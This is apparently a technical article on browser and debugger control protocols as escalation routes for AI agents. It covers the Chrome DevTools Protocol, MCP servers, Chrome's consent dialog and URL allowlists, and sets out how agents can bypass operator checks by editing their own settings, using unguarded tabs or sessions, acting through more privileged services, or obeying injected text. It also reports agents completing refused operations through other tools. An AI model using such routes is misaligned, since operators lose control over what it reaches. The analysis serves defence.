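# Debugging and automation protocols as escalation routes for AI agents

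## What control protocols are and why checks on agents can miss them

A control protocol is an interface through which one program inspects or commands another. Software developers use these protocols daily. A debugger uses one to pause a running program and read its memory, and a test script uses one to open a browser, fill in a form and record what happens. Others let programs start and stop containers (isolated environments that each hold a program and its files) or create and delete servers in a cloud account. The designers of these protocols expected the user to be a trusted person or a script that such a person had written.

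AI agents now make the same connections. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. Its operator usually sets rules for it, such as using only certain sites, changing files only in one folder, and leaving the production servers alone. Checks that sit beside or above the control protocol enforce these rules. The protocol allows more than the rules do, so an agent with access to it can often go further than its operator intended, and the checks may not detect it.

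### Agents, tools and MCP servers

A language model on its own only produces text. Granados (2026) explains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that the model suggests steps, but the user has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email by hand, and the model guesses at anything the user has not told it.

Tools take the person out of that loop. A tool is an operation outside the model, such as a file write or a database query, that the model can request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a call proceeds. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured request naming one of them and its arguments. A host program then carries out the request and returns the result to the model, where it can influence the next request. Because the host program performs the operation, a check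 can run before the request is executed. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, identifies this ability to act on connected systems as what separates agents from earlier generative models.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to software. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A server for browser work might offer the agent a tool for opening a page and translate each request into commands in the browser's control protocol. The agent then gets a short list of operations, while the server has a connection that can control the whole browser.

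Such a connection is called a session. While it is open, the client can control a target such as a tab, a process or a container. MCP also used sessions between agent and server until the version of 28 July 2026 removed them. Each request is now sent separately, and a server that needs to keep information between calls issues a handle, which the model passes back (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that drives a browser or a debugger can still keep sessions open with it, and those are the sessions discussed here.

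### Interfaces built for a trusted caller

Debugging tools show the original assumption most plainly. gdbserver is a small program that lets the long-established debugger GDB work on another machine. GNU's *gdbserver Program* warns that it has no built-in security and that a connection gives access to the target with the same privileges as the user running gdbserver. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, has a debugging interface that uses the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which has no authentication of its own. The Node.js guide states that any application on the same machine has unrestricted access to the debugger, and that this is by design so that local debuggers can attach conveniently.

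There is a respectable argument for letting some debugger connections go without a password. In a 2018 discussion on the GDB developers' mailing list, archived at Sourceware, a contributor considered a connection point inside a folder that only one user can open, and reasoned that any process able to connect there "has already proved its right to run code under your user id". A password would add nothing, because the process could already do everything the debugger could do for it. A weaker debugger would not be much use either, since a debugger has to be able to read and alter whatever the program contains.

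Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that an agent on a developer's machine runs by default with the full authority of the developer's account. The agent can therefore prove its right to run code as that user. However, its operator may have wanted it to use only a fraction of that authority, and the protocol cannot represent that limit. In most of the cases below, the protocols work as their designers intended, but the caller is now an agent.

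### The reference monitor and its three conditions

The standard test for a check of this kind comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The study examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might write a hostile program. Anderson found that commercial systems of the time could not support this because their designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain accidents.

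It proposed a component called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the allowed operations in each cell. For an agent, the columns would include browser tabs, files, running processes and cloud accounts.

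A monitor needs *interception*, which means that it sees an agent's action before the action takes effect and can block or record it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) makes the same distinction for system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system. Its design evaluates a call before executing it, so a denied operation never happens, whereas a tool that watches events can only react to them. A check that intercepts actions must also meet Anderson's three conditions to count as a reference monitor.

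**The monitor must be tamper-proof.** If the agent can alter the monitor, the monitor's reports are unreliable. The agent must be unable to rewrite the policy, stop the checking process or change the settings on which it depends. Li and colleagues argue that rules written into the agent's prompt fail this requirement because they reach the model in the same stream as the untrusted text they should govern. Moving the rules outside the model helps only if the agent cannot edit them there. In the most permissive mode, all three command-line coding agents in their experiments could edit their own settings files, though the researchers did not test whether the agents adopted the changes. A second language model acting as monitor is harder to assess. In the same experiments, two such monitors correctly blocked the action in all ten trials in which the monitoring model returned a broken reply or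 none. However, both also read text that the agent had written, and the researchers did not test whether such text could sway them.

**The monitor must check every use.** Anderson added a corollary that if the monitor suspends its checks for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same conditions. For an agent, this means covering every path to an effect, and a check on one tool covers only one path. *Kairos* (2026) applies the condition literally by putting the monitor on the host machine, at the layer through which all input and output passes, so that it handles every event in both directions. Full coverage is tedious to establish, and claims of it can be wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), an operating-system design for controlling agents' tools, first reported 123 paths from agent to system, all of them checked. A later count found 59 paths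 with checks on 43, and the claim was withdrawn. The checks did cover the tool calls, but the remaining gaps included six at the lower level of system calls.

**It must be small enough to verify.** Unless someone can analyse and test the monitor completely, nobody can know whether it meets the other two conditions. Li and colleagues judge that sandboxes on the host machine can meet all three conditions. They rate interception of tool calls, and any monitor whose correctness depends on a model, as only partly verifiable. Control protocols make this condition hard to meet. A check that allows some commands and blocks others is reliable only if its author knows what every allowed command can do, and these protocols have large interfaces that change with each release of the software behind them.

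### Authority that comes with the connection

Even a perfect monitor would allow a good deal of harm if it enforced a permissive policy, so the amount of authority an agent holds also matters. Under the principle of least privilege, a program holds only the authority its present job needs. Bengio and colleagues put this principle first among their ten for managing agents, and researchers have begun to test how well agents can work under it. The principle is harder to apply to an agent because the agent chooses how to reach its goal. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a report that an agent could prepare either on the user's machine or by sending the records to an outside service. The second method may require every permission the agent is given for it, even if the agent could have prepared the report without them.

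Ambient authority is the opposite arrangement. A program has it when its rights come from where it runs or who started it, and apply to every request it makes without the program having to specify which right it is using or for whom. Sessions in a control protocol commonly work this way, so whoever holds the open connection has the same permission for later tasks as for the current one.

Hardy (1988) showed in *The Confused Deputy* that ambient authority can go wrong even when no code is faulty. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler used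 its own permission to overwrite it, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the operators who had licensed it, and no way to indicate to the system which of them it was acting for. Such a program is called a confused deputy because it has more authority than its caller and is led to use it on the caller's behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves the holder's right to it. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file. The user could not have directed the compiler to the billing file, having no ticket for it.

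Language models bring the problem back in a form that is harder to fix. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs and receives one with hidden text telling it to approve the candidate. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. That advice is sound, but it depends on checks that a control protocol can undo.

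### Three ways a control protocol defeats a check

*The client can change the setting that enforces the rule.* Many control protocols let a client configure the target as well as operate it. If a rule about permitted sites is stored in the browser's configuration, and the agent's connection can write to that configuration, the agent can change or remove the rule, so the rule is not tamper-proof. The fix is to store the rule where the connection cannot change it.

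*The client can open a session to which the check is not attached.* The check works correctly on the session it is attached to, but the protocol allows others, so the check does not run on every use of the protocol.

Suppose an operator allows an agent to visit only two sites but applies this rule to just one browser tab, A, when the agent's interface can also reach tabs B and C. The check blocks a request for a forbidden site in A, but the agent can load the same site in B, and the check's log will have no record of it.

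Guarding only tab A does not limit which sites the agent can reach, because one unguarded tab is enough to reach any of them. Zhou and Zhang's general requirement, in simplified form, is E ⊆ P, meaning that every effect the controls leave possible (E) must be one the policy permits (P). In the example, P contains the two approved sites, in any tab. E contains those two sites in tab A and every site on the web in tabs B and C, so the requirement is not met. Refining the rule on tab A would not change this. The operator can instead apply the rule to the whole browser, so that every tab starts under it, or give the agent an interface that reaches only tab A.

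*The client can ask a more powerful service to act.* A check may confine the agent's own process completely but miss an effect that takes place in another process with wider rights. Anderson described an early instance on the Honeywell 635 computer, whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write a device, though, the program had to call the supervisor, GCOS III, which did the work on the user's behalf and ran mostly with the memory check suspended. The supervisor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify it as a monitor, and testers had already broken into it more than once.

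Container engines and cloud services now often play the role of that supervisor. Some are confused deputies in Hardy's sense, which can be tricked into using the wrong party's authority. Others work as documented and carry out operations for any caller that can reach them. In both cases, either the service has to check each request against the agent's own rights or the agent has to lose access to the service.

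### Three causes of misuse

The same command can arrive through a control protocol for different reasons, and a defence against one may not protect against the others.

An agent may act on text that an attacker has injected into a web page or email it reads. The attacker never connects to the protocol and needs no credentials for it. Requiring the caller to authenticate does not help, because the call comes from the proper client over the proper connection. Filters and training that make models less likely to obey injected instructions reduce the risk, though David C doubts that they will ever remove it.

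An agent may also overreach to finish a task when nobody is attacking it. If one operation fails or is refused, it tries another that produces the same result. Li and colleagues observed this in a small set of runs with no attacker, in which a model completed a refused operation through a different tool. Their experiments tested whether boundaries hold, so they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. Screening incoming text for attacks doesn't help here because there is no hostile text to find.

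An outside attacker may also reach the interface directly, with no agent involved. Node.js warns that if a developer exposes the debugger on a public address, any client that can reach the address can run arbitrary code. By default the debugger accepts connections only from the same machine, and further checks stop ordinary websites from connecting through the user's browser. These defences are older and better understood than those against injected text and overreach, but they do nothing about an agent already running on the machine. Giving the agent a narrow set of operations limits the damage from injected text and overreach, but it doesn't stop an outsider if the full interface is still open.

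## Chrome DevTools Protocol: full control of a browser

Most tools that let an agent use Chrome connect through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP). Google built CDP for the browser's developer tools, the panel where web developers inspect a page, watch its network traffic and step through its code. Puppeteer and Playwright, two popular libraries for automating browsers, also use it, as does Chrome DevTools for agents, Google's MCP server for Chrome. *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (Chrome for Developers, 2026) announced the server's stable release in May.

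### Messages, targets and sessions

A client sends the browser commands, and the browser returns a result or an error for each one. The browser also sends events to report that something has happened, such as a page requesting an image. Commands and events are both written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. They are grouped by subject into domains, as Chrome for Developers' *Chrome DevTools Protocol* explains. The Network domain covers traffic, and the DOM domain covers the tree of elements that makes up a page. A client receives a domain's events only after switching them on.

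A target is anything a client can inspect or debug. Chromium's *Chrome DevTools Protocol Contribution Guidelines*, written for programmers on the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that each target has an identifier and a type, and that the type determines which domains it supports. The page in a tab is a target, and so is a worker, a script that runs in the background with no page of its own. A client can run JavaScript in a worker, but the DOM domain isn't available there. A frame, which is a smaller page embedded in a larger one, shares the surrounding page's target if both run in the same operating-system process. Otherwise it has its own, so a frame can change target when it loads a new address. The browser itself also has a target, which accepts commands that affect the whole browser or a whole profile.

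To work on a target, the client opens a session with it. One target can have several open sessions, so a developer can keep the tools panel open on a page while a test script controls it. Under the guidelines for Chromium's programmers, code that serves one session should not override browser state that another session has changed, unless the client explicitly requests it. This convention among trusted tools does not restrict access.

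Each tab also belongs to a browser context, a group of tabs with its own cookies and stored data, much like an incognito window. One browser can hold several contexts.

Anyone who filters commands for an agent has to keep up with a changing set of commands. Chromium promises to keep ordinary commands compatible for a time, but it may change those marked experimental without notice. Chrome now has two releases a month, according to Chrome for Developers' *New in DevTools* (2026). To limit the protocol's growth, Chromium's guidelines allow a new function only if at least one client needs it immediately. But the protocol then contains everything that any client has needed, and every client on the debugging port gets all of it.

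### What a connected client can read and change

*When your user is an AI agent*, a personal account by a member of the Chrome DevTools team, lists what a client can do. A client can attach to any open tab, read the full content of the page and run any JavaScript there. It can fill in forms, go to other addresses and intercept network traffic. It can also read the data that sites have stored in the browser, including every cookie.

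Websites use cookies to recognise someone who has already signed in, so a person who copies the right cookie can often use the account without the password or the second login step. Sites can mark a cookie so that scripts on their own pages cannot read it, which limits the damage from a malicious script, but a CDP client can still read the cookie.

Most of the web's other protections don't constrain the client either. Browsers stop one site from reading another site's data, and a site can restrict which scripts run on its pages. These rules protect pages from each other, but the client works from outside the pages. Chromium's guidelines note that it can visit any site and access all of that site's data. Chrome for Developers' *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents* says that an agent connected to a signed-in browser can effectively act on the user's behalf.

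The guidelines also warn clients to expect data from untrusted sources, such as malicious pages. For a conventional debugger, this means handling odd input without crashing. An agent is also exposed to prompt injection, and it could use all the authority just described to carry out an injected instruction.

### Why the port asks for no password

When someone starts Chrome with remote debugging switched on, the browser opens a port, a numbered connection point that any program on the same machine can connect to. The connection's address contains a random identifier, but local programs can look it up, so it doesn't work as a password. The team member says this isn't a bug, because the designers assumed the client could be trusted.

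That assumption follows from a wider view of what a browser can defend against. In *Encrypting cookies and cache*, a discussion on a Chromium mailing list, a participant who wanted Chrome to encrypt more of its data learned that this would achieve little, because Chrome needs the key to read its own files and, in most realistic cases, an attacker on the same machine could get the key too. In an older Chromium code review, a programmer used similar reasoning to propose hiding some of Chrome's warning messages while the debugging port was open, arguing that the port "leaves a browser wide open anyway" and that a user with it switched on was already compromised.

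Chrome restricts browser extensions more than other clients of the protocol. Extensions use it through a special interface, and Chromium's guidelines explain that some commands contain extra checks to stop an extension from reading the computer's files or escaping the browser's sandbox. Other clients don't face these checks, so an agent that connects through the debugging port gets the trust meant for a developer's own tools. The checks on extensions mainly protect the computer, however. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of web agent security, points out that extension-based agents work inside the user's active browser and have direct access to its tabs and signed-in sessions.

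### Browser contexts and separate profiles

An operator might use a new browser context to keep an agent away from personal accounts, since it starts without the user's cookies. But the DevTools team added contexts with separate storage to Google's MCP server so that someone testing a chat application could have two users signed in at once. With a context for each user, the application treats them as separate people, and neither user's page can read the other's cookies.

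The client can read both. The team member explains that contexts are logical partitions within one browser process, and any client connected to the browser can list and attach to targets in every context. Contexts separate website sessions, not clients. If an operator assigned the two chat users to two different agents over the same browser connection, each agent could access both accounts. The team member says the team did not design contexts as a security boundary and that they do not act as one.

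A separate profile provides the stronger isolation. Chrome keeps each user's cookies, history and saved credentials in a data directory on disk. If the operator starts another copy of Chrome with a different directory, it runs as a separate process with its own data and encryption key. A client connected to that copy can control everything in it, but the user's everyday accounts are not in it. According to the team member, nothing can pass between the debugging session and the user's real profile. That is a reasonable description of the browser connection, but a coding agent usually has other tools, and a separate profile does not restrict what they can reach on the machine.

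How much a profile protects also depends on what people put in it. Google's MCP server starts Chrome with a dedicated profile by default, which keeps the agent out of the user's own. However, Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents* says that the server does not clear this profile between runs and that all copies of the server share it. If a developer signs in to an account there for one task, an agent working on another task may still have access to it. To avoid this, the server can use a temporary profile and delete it when the browser closes. Browsers that run on a provider's machines can have the same problem. *Mind the Web* notes that some remote agents accept users' credentials and retain them between sessions.

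The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that agents that use a browser have a profile with only the accounts the task requires, test accounts where possible, no unrelated tabs and no unlocked password manager. It adds that an incognito window does not isolate accounts if the agent's extension and the login state are still available in it. Restricting the profile this way applies least privilege to the browser's contents, which is useful because the protocol cannot limit the client's privileges.

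### Cookie theft and the Chrome 136 change

Google's first big change to remote debugging in this period was a response to cookie theft and had little to do with agents. Chrome had long encrypted cookies on disk, but *Local Data Encryption in Chromium* (2020) explained that programs running as the same user, including malware, could generally get the key. The encryption did help if someone stole an unprotected laptop or a badly configured server exposed the profile folder, because the key was stored elsewhere.

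In July 2024, Google (2024) introduced App-Bound Encryption on Windows to counter such software. It ties the encryption key to Chrome, so another program run by the same user can no longer simply decrypt the cookies. Google said it aimed to make theft harder to carry out and easier to notice, but did not promise to prevent it altogether.

The measure led attackers to change their methods. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reported a substantial drop in this type of account hijacking, followed by an increase in attackers extracting cookies through remote debugging, a method people had discussed since 2018. Harris gave no figures, but cited Google's internal data along with public tools and blog posts. The encryption was sound, but attackers no longer needed the key, because Chrome was allowed to decrypt the cookies and would pass them to any debugging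 client. This is an example of a client getting a more powerful program to act on its behalf.

From version 136, Chrome ignores the switches that turn on remote debugging if they apply to the default data directory. Developers who want to use them have to name a different directory, whose data is encrypted with a different key. Malicious software can therefore no longer open the user's everyday profile by starting Chrome with these switches. Chrome for Testing, a separate version of the browser meant for automation, keeps the old behaviour.

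The protocol itself did not change, and the port still has no password. Google warns in the instructions for its MCP server that any application on the machine can connect to an open port and control the browser, and it advises people not to visit sensitive sites while the port is open. Version 136 also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a connection it is supposed to have. If the separate profile is signed in to an account, the agent can use that account, whether it is following the user's request or an instruction hidden in a page.

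### Chrome 144: a connection to the live browser

The separate profile was safer but often inconvenient. A developer might have spent ten minutes reaching the step in a checkout process where an error appears, and an agent in a fresh browser would have to repeat those steps. Company dashboards often require a login that the agent cannot complete, and some sites block sign-ins from automated browsers. Chrome for Developers' *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* gives cases like these as the reason for letting an agent take over a browser where the user is already signed in.

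Google announced the feature in December 2025, and it arrived with Chrome 144. It lets a debugging client use the default profile again, which version 136 had prevented, but only with a person's consent. Chrome for Developers' *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes the process. Remote debugging is off until the user enables it on a Chrome settings page. When the MCP server then requests a connection, Chrome shows a dialog in which the user can allow or refuse it. During the connection, a banner across the top of the window states that automated test software is controlling the browser. The team member adds that an agent or script cannot switch the feature on, and that an approval ends when the tool disconnects or the browser restarts.

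Google says the dialog is meant to prevent misuse by malicious actors, and the design suits that threat. If a program tries to connect without the user's knowledge, the user now sees a permission request. The banner reminds users who approved a connection and forgot about it. Anyone who never enables the feature is unaffected.

Once the user clicks Allow, however, the agent has the same broad authority as any other CDP client. Google's documentation says that it can reach all data in the browser profile, including open tabs, cookies and stored site data, and advises people to use the feature only with agents they trust. The MCP server can access every open window of the profile, so a developer who wants help with one page also exposes an email account open in another. The user approves only the connection, not the clicks, page visits or scripts that follow, although the team member describes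 the design as keeping a human in the loop "at every step". The banner doesn't show what the agent is doing or in which tab. The consent step is useful against an unknown program but offers much less protection against an approved agent that overreaches or follows injected text.

Google has since proposed finer control. In November 2026, Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026) reported a plan for restricted sessions in which agents would request permission before they navigate, click or run scripts. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) also described it as a proposal. Users would make decisions closer to the time of each action, but they would have to make more of them.

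### Should Chrome remember an approval?

Many developers already find it excessive to approve every connection. Someone who restarts the browser or the agent several times a day has to approve the same tool each time, and the MCP server's public repository has a feature request for approvals that persist across restarts. Participants in the discussion have proposed a checkbox to remember the user's choice, a startup setting that authorises connections in advance, and a token that an approved tool could present when it reconnects.

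A Chrome team member replied that the team knew of no simple solution that wouldn't also give any program on the machine easy access to the user's Chrome data. They raised this objection to all three proposals, since each would allow access to the browser without a person present. Remembering an approval is safe only if Chrome can distinguish the approved tool from every other program running under the same account, and the protocol has no authentication that would let it do so. The dialog avoids this problem by asking the user, who knows whether they have just started an agent.

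But a dialog protects only people who read it. In March 2026, xnx posted the feature to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in a thread titled *Let your Coding Agent debug the browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP*. Users there disagreed about how much protection consent provides. One was content as long as the feature stayed off by default, and suggested an extra warning like the one Chrome shows before someone pastes code into its developer console. Another replied that for something this powerful, warnings and opt-ins were "security theater more than protection", and that most users dismiss the pasting warning by reflex. A third described keeping a finger on the escape key while watching an agent, and another user replied that people become less vigilant once they start to feel safe.

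Nobody in the thread offered measurements to support these opinions. Frequent dialogs may teach people to click Allow without thinking, but a remembered approval removes any chance that they will notice something odd. The Chrome team's caution seems right as long as one approval gives access to the whole profile. Remembering a choice would be less risky if the approval covered only a single tab, for example, because a mistaken connection would expose much less.

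Google has kept the dialog for now. Its current configuration guide at Chrome for Developers describes a permission request when the agent tries to connect, and lists no option to remember the answer. The recent MCP server changes listed in Chrome for Developers' *New in DevTools* (2026), dated 13 November, concern debugging features and settings files and do not alter the approval process.

### Three settings with different risks

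The team member argues that people who call browser access for agents unsafe are treating several different situations as one. All of them use the same protocol, but they differ in which people and programs can reach the browser, and in some there may be nobody available to approve anything.

On a developer's own machine, one person usually works with one agent and can watch what it does. The team member compares the risk to giving the agent a terminal. A developer who lets software packages run their own installation scripts already places similar trust in them, and an agent with a terminal could read the browser's cookie file directly. The comparison is fair for tools that run with the developer's full authority, but it understates what the protocol adds. Where App-Bound Encryption is active, the cookie file is little use to other programs, while a debugging client gets the cookies in readable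 form.

The team member also compares the live connection to sharing a screen with a colleague. Both require trust and supervision, but a colleague on a call sees only the shared window, while the agent can also read the browser's cookies. A dedicated profile with a test account is enough for most debugging. The live connection makes sense when the problem exists only in the developer's current session, and closing unrelated windows first reduces what the agent can reach.

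**Shared test systems.** Teams often run browsers on a shared server, for example to test each new version of their software automatically. Several people or programs may then have access to the same browser, and nobody is there to answer an approval dialog when the tests run overnight. The team member recommends a separate data directory and a separate Chrome process for each job. Separate contexts within one browser would use fewer resources, but every client of that browser could reach every job's accounts.

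When several agents share one instance of Google's MCP server, each request can include a tab's identifier, and the server sends the request to that tab. This keeps two agents from accidentally typing into each other's pages, but it does not isolate them. Google describes the feature as routing for agents that work at the same time, and recommends temporary profiles for separate sessions that should not share a profile.

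Chrome for Testing suits these systems because it still accepts the older way of connecting, and test browsers should contain no personal data. The main protection is therefore the team's discipline in keeping such data out. If someone signs in to a production account on the shared server, the version 136 rule won't stop a debugging client from accessing that account.

**Unattended fleets of agents.** A company might run hundreds of agents that collect information or compare prices across the web, with nobody watching any single session to notice a strange click. The agents read many pages written by strangers, so prompt injection is a constant risk. The team member considers this the least solved of the three cases. Screen sharing is no longer a useful comparison, and the team member admits to having no good replacement.

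A clean, disposable profile is again the best starting point, because an agent cannot leak a personal account that is not in its browser. The agent still has any accounts the job needs, however. Operators can limit the sites it visits, though an approved site may carry hostile text in an advertisement or a user's comment. They can also keep records and check for unexpected page visits or data transfers, but the team member finds that most teams focus on making their agents work and leave auditing until later, if they do it at all.

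Google has added defences to Chrome's own agent features, including a classifier that checks for injected instructions and a separate model that compares proposed actions with the user's intent. This model does not read the page content, so it should be harder for a page to mislead. The team member considers both defences real improvements but not a complete answer. In a fleet, the harm a successful attack can do therefore depends largely on the accounts and data in each browser.

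### Firefox's Remote Agent

Firefox has a comparable interface called the Remote Agent, a browser component that, despite its name, has nothing to do with AI. It uses WebDriver BiDi, a browser automation protocol that browser makers are developing as a common standard. AI agents can also use it through Mozilla's own MCP server for Firefox, which manages tabs through WebDriver BiDi (Cubbins, 2026, *Firefox DevTools MCP 0.10.6 adds automated PDF printing and smoother tab handling*).

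According to Mozilla's *Security aspects of the Remote Agent*, Firefox's remote interface starts only if someone launches the browser with a particular option, and it accepts connections only from the same machine. By default it rejects requests that carry the label browsers attach to traffic from web pages, which helps stop a website from connecting through the user's browser. Like Chrome's debugging port, it has no authentication, and it does not encrypt its messages. Mozilla tells anyone offering access over a network to supply their own encryption, authentication and authorization.

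Firefox also restricts clients to acting within tabs by default. The person who starts Firefox has to grant system access separately before a client can use the browser's internal functions or interact with the host machine. Chromium's guidelines describe similar restrictions only for extensions. Firefox's default protects the computer better than it protects the user's accounts, because a client without system access can still simulate clicks and typing, intercept traffic and extract cookies.

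The decision to allow control of Firefox comes once, when the browser starts, and Mozilla's documentation doesn't describe an approval for each connection like the one in Chrome 144. Mozilla justifies this design by arguing that if an attacker can already run commands under the user's account, the browser can do little to keep its secrets safe.

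## Restricted interfaces for browser agents

Every client on Chrome's debugging port gets access to the whole browser, so an operator who wants an agent to have less access has to add a restriction. This can be a narrowing wrapper, a component that holds a powerful interface and offers the agent only a limited set of operations on it, or a rule in the browser itself that applies to every client. Developers have published both kinds and often say what their checks miss.

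### Chrome's debugger interface for extensions

Chrome offered a restricted version of the protocol years before AI agents began to use browsers. Google's *chrome.debugger* describes this version as an alternate transport for remote debugging, for use by browser extensions. An extension's developer has to declare the debugger permission in its manifest, the file that lists what the extension may do. The extension can then attach to one or more tabs and send them commands.

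Chrome accepts an extension's commands from only 27 domains on this route, a limit Google says is for security. These exclude the domain for managing the browser as a whole but include those for page content, network traffic, stored data, simulated input and scripts. With those, an agent can do most of what the user could do in a signed-in account.

Chrome enforces the list, so neither the extension nor an agent working through it can add a domain. The limit is crude, though, because it sorts commands by subject. An operator cannot use it to allow a shopping site and block a banking site, since the same commands work on both.

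A developer could write a rule about sites into the extension, but the rule would have to cover the whole tab. Since Chrome 125, an extension can add the targets of embedded frames to its main session and ask Chrome to attach to them automatically. Google warns that automatic attachment reaches only immediate child frames, so the developer has to repeat the step for every frame inside another frame.

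### Playwright's origin lists

Playwright's MCP server lets operators list the origins that the browser may and may not request, and it checks the blocklist first. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port that browsers use to tell one site from another. A separate guardrail limits the agent's file access to its workspace folders and stops the browser from opening local files as pages.

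Playwright's *Configuration* calls both of these "convenience defenses to catch unintended access, not a security boundary". The lists do not affect redirects, which are replies that send the browser to a different address, and a determined party can work around the lists. They will usually stop an agent that guesses a wrong address or goes to an unrelated site by mistake, but an operator should not expect them to stop an agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

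The server handles passwords similarly. The operator stores them in a file, the agent types a placeholder, and the server puts the real value into the page. If that value appears in a tool's response, the server removes it before the response reaches the model. Playwright describes this, too, as a convenience and not a security boundary.

Another Playwright page, *Networking and Security*, treats the lists as more reliable. It recommends network policies "to ensure that your agent only accesses trusted content". It also tells people never to browse untrusted content with Playwright, because a page could break out of the browser and run code on the machine. This advice makes sense only if the lists are dependable. Together, the two pages say that the agent should stay on trusted sites and that Playwright's own lists cannot guarantee it.

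For real isolation, Playwright refers operators to permissions in the MCP client, the program that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls. The client can withhold a tool or ask the user before each call. These permissions are a good way to take an operation away from an agent, but they are less useful for controlling where a page load ends up, because the client allows or blocks each call before the browser has contacted any server.

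### Tool groups and URL patterns in Chrome's MCP server

Google's MCP server for Chrome starts with broad access, which operators can reduce. In the instructions for version 1.1.1, Google lists 45 tools in ten groups. Operators can switch off whole groups, such as the tools for network traffic or for simulated input.

The number of tools an agent has left is a poor measure of its authority. According to Chrome for Developers, a slim mode for basic tasks leaves only three tools, which open pages, take screenshots and run scripts. A script can read a page, fill in its forms and press its buttons, so an agent in slim mode keeps most of its power over the page. Script execution is on by default, but operators can turn it off with a separate setting, which also makes the server refuse certain addresses that can contain code.

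To restrict which sites the agent can reach, the operator supplies either a list of URL patterns to block or a list to allow. When the server connects, it silently detaches from any tab with a forbidden address. The browser then refuses forbidden requests, including those for a page's images and scripts. *When your user is an AI agent*, by a member of the Chrome DevTools team, attributes the feature to the requirements of companies that wanted to adopt the server.

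Google has described the feature's strength inconsistently. In June, *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 150)* (2026) said that the patterns "enforce strict browsing scope security". But the Chrome DevTools project, which maintains the server, warns in the server's security policy that the patterns are not a complete network sandbox. They apply only to DevTools targets, and only while the server is attached to them. When the maintainers added this warning, they also changed the option's description from restricting "network access" to restricting the "browser's network access".

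The policy is the better guide. The browser does the blocking, but the rule belongs to the server's session, so it doesn't cover tabs outside that session and it ends when the server disconnects. The same gap appears in the earlier example, where an operator guards tab A but leaves B and C unguarded. For full control of the network, the maintainers recommend an operating-system sandbox or a virtual machine.

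The server also makes some requests of its own. mturac (2026) pointed out in *fix*, a proposed change to the server's code, that the URL patterns did not cover certain files the server downloads directly. The server already checked local files against the permitted folders, but the developers had applied the URL patterns to only one way of reaching the network and overlooked these downloads. The proposed change checks the address before the download begins. Reviewers broadly approved and asked that the server also reject malformed patterns at startup.

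An allowlist also requires Chrome 149 or later, which can be a problem when a provider hosts the browser. In August 2026, Classmethod's *I tried to use the Chrome DevTools MCP URL allowlist* described a test with Cloudflare's Kitesurf, which reported its version as Chrome 145, and the allowlist option did not work. Without it, the agent could open pages and take screenshots, but the operator could only review the addresses afterwards. Classmethod advised against relying on this review for production systems or administration panels, because it cannot stop a request that has already been sent.

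### Navigation lists inside Chromium

In 2026, Chromium's developers added a check on navigations (loading a new page in a tab or frame) that does not depend on the client's cooperation. It applies when a protocol session controls the tab. The operator can supply an allowlist, a blocklist or both through the browser's launch options (Chromium, 2026).

The browser decides each case as follows:

1. If the operator has supplied no rules, it allows the navigation.
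2. If a rule matches the destination, it follows that rule.
3. If no rule matches, it refuses the navigation when there is an allowlist and permits it when there is only a blocklist.

If the allowlist contains a shop and a documentation site, the agent can open either, but the browser refuses a news site because it matches no rule. If the operator had written only a blocklist containing one bank, the news site would load. An empty allowlist blocks everything, but mturac's proposed change to the MCP server treats an empty allowlist as no restriction, so operators who use both need to know which convention applies.

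The check runs in a navigation throttle, a type of component that Chromium (2015) provides for tracking navigations and intervening in them. Chromium (2026) defines the new throttle for tabs under protocol control. It applies the rules when a request starts and again when a site redirects it. An approved site therefore cannot redirect the agent's tab to a forbidden one. Playwright's lists do not cover such redirects.

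In another respect, the check is narrower than the MCP server's URL patterns. It applies only to navigations, so it does not cover images, scripts and data that a page loads for itself, which the patterns cover while the server is attached. The navigation rules depend only on the destination, so an operator cannot, for example, allow a payment site only when the agent arrives from an approved shop. The rules also do not limit what the agent does on a site once it has arrived.

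The underlying component could support finer decisions. It has hooks for asking the user to confirm a site and for checking a company's policy, but the version for protocol clients uses only the lists.

### Origin limits in Chrome's own agent

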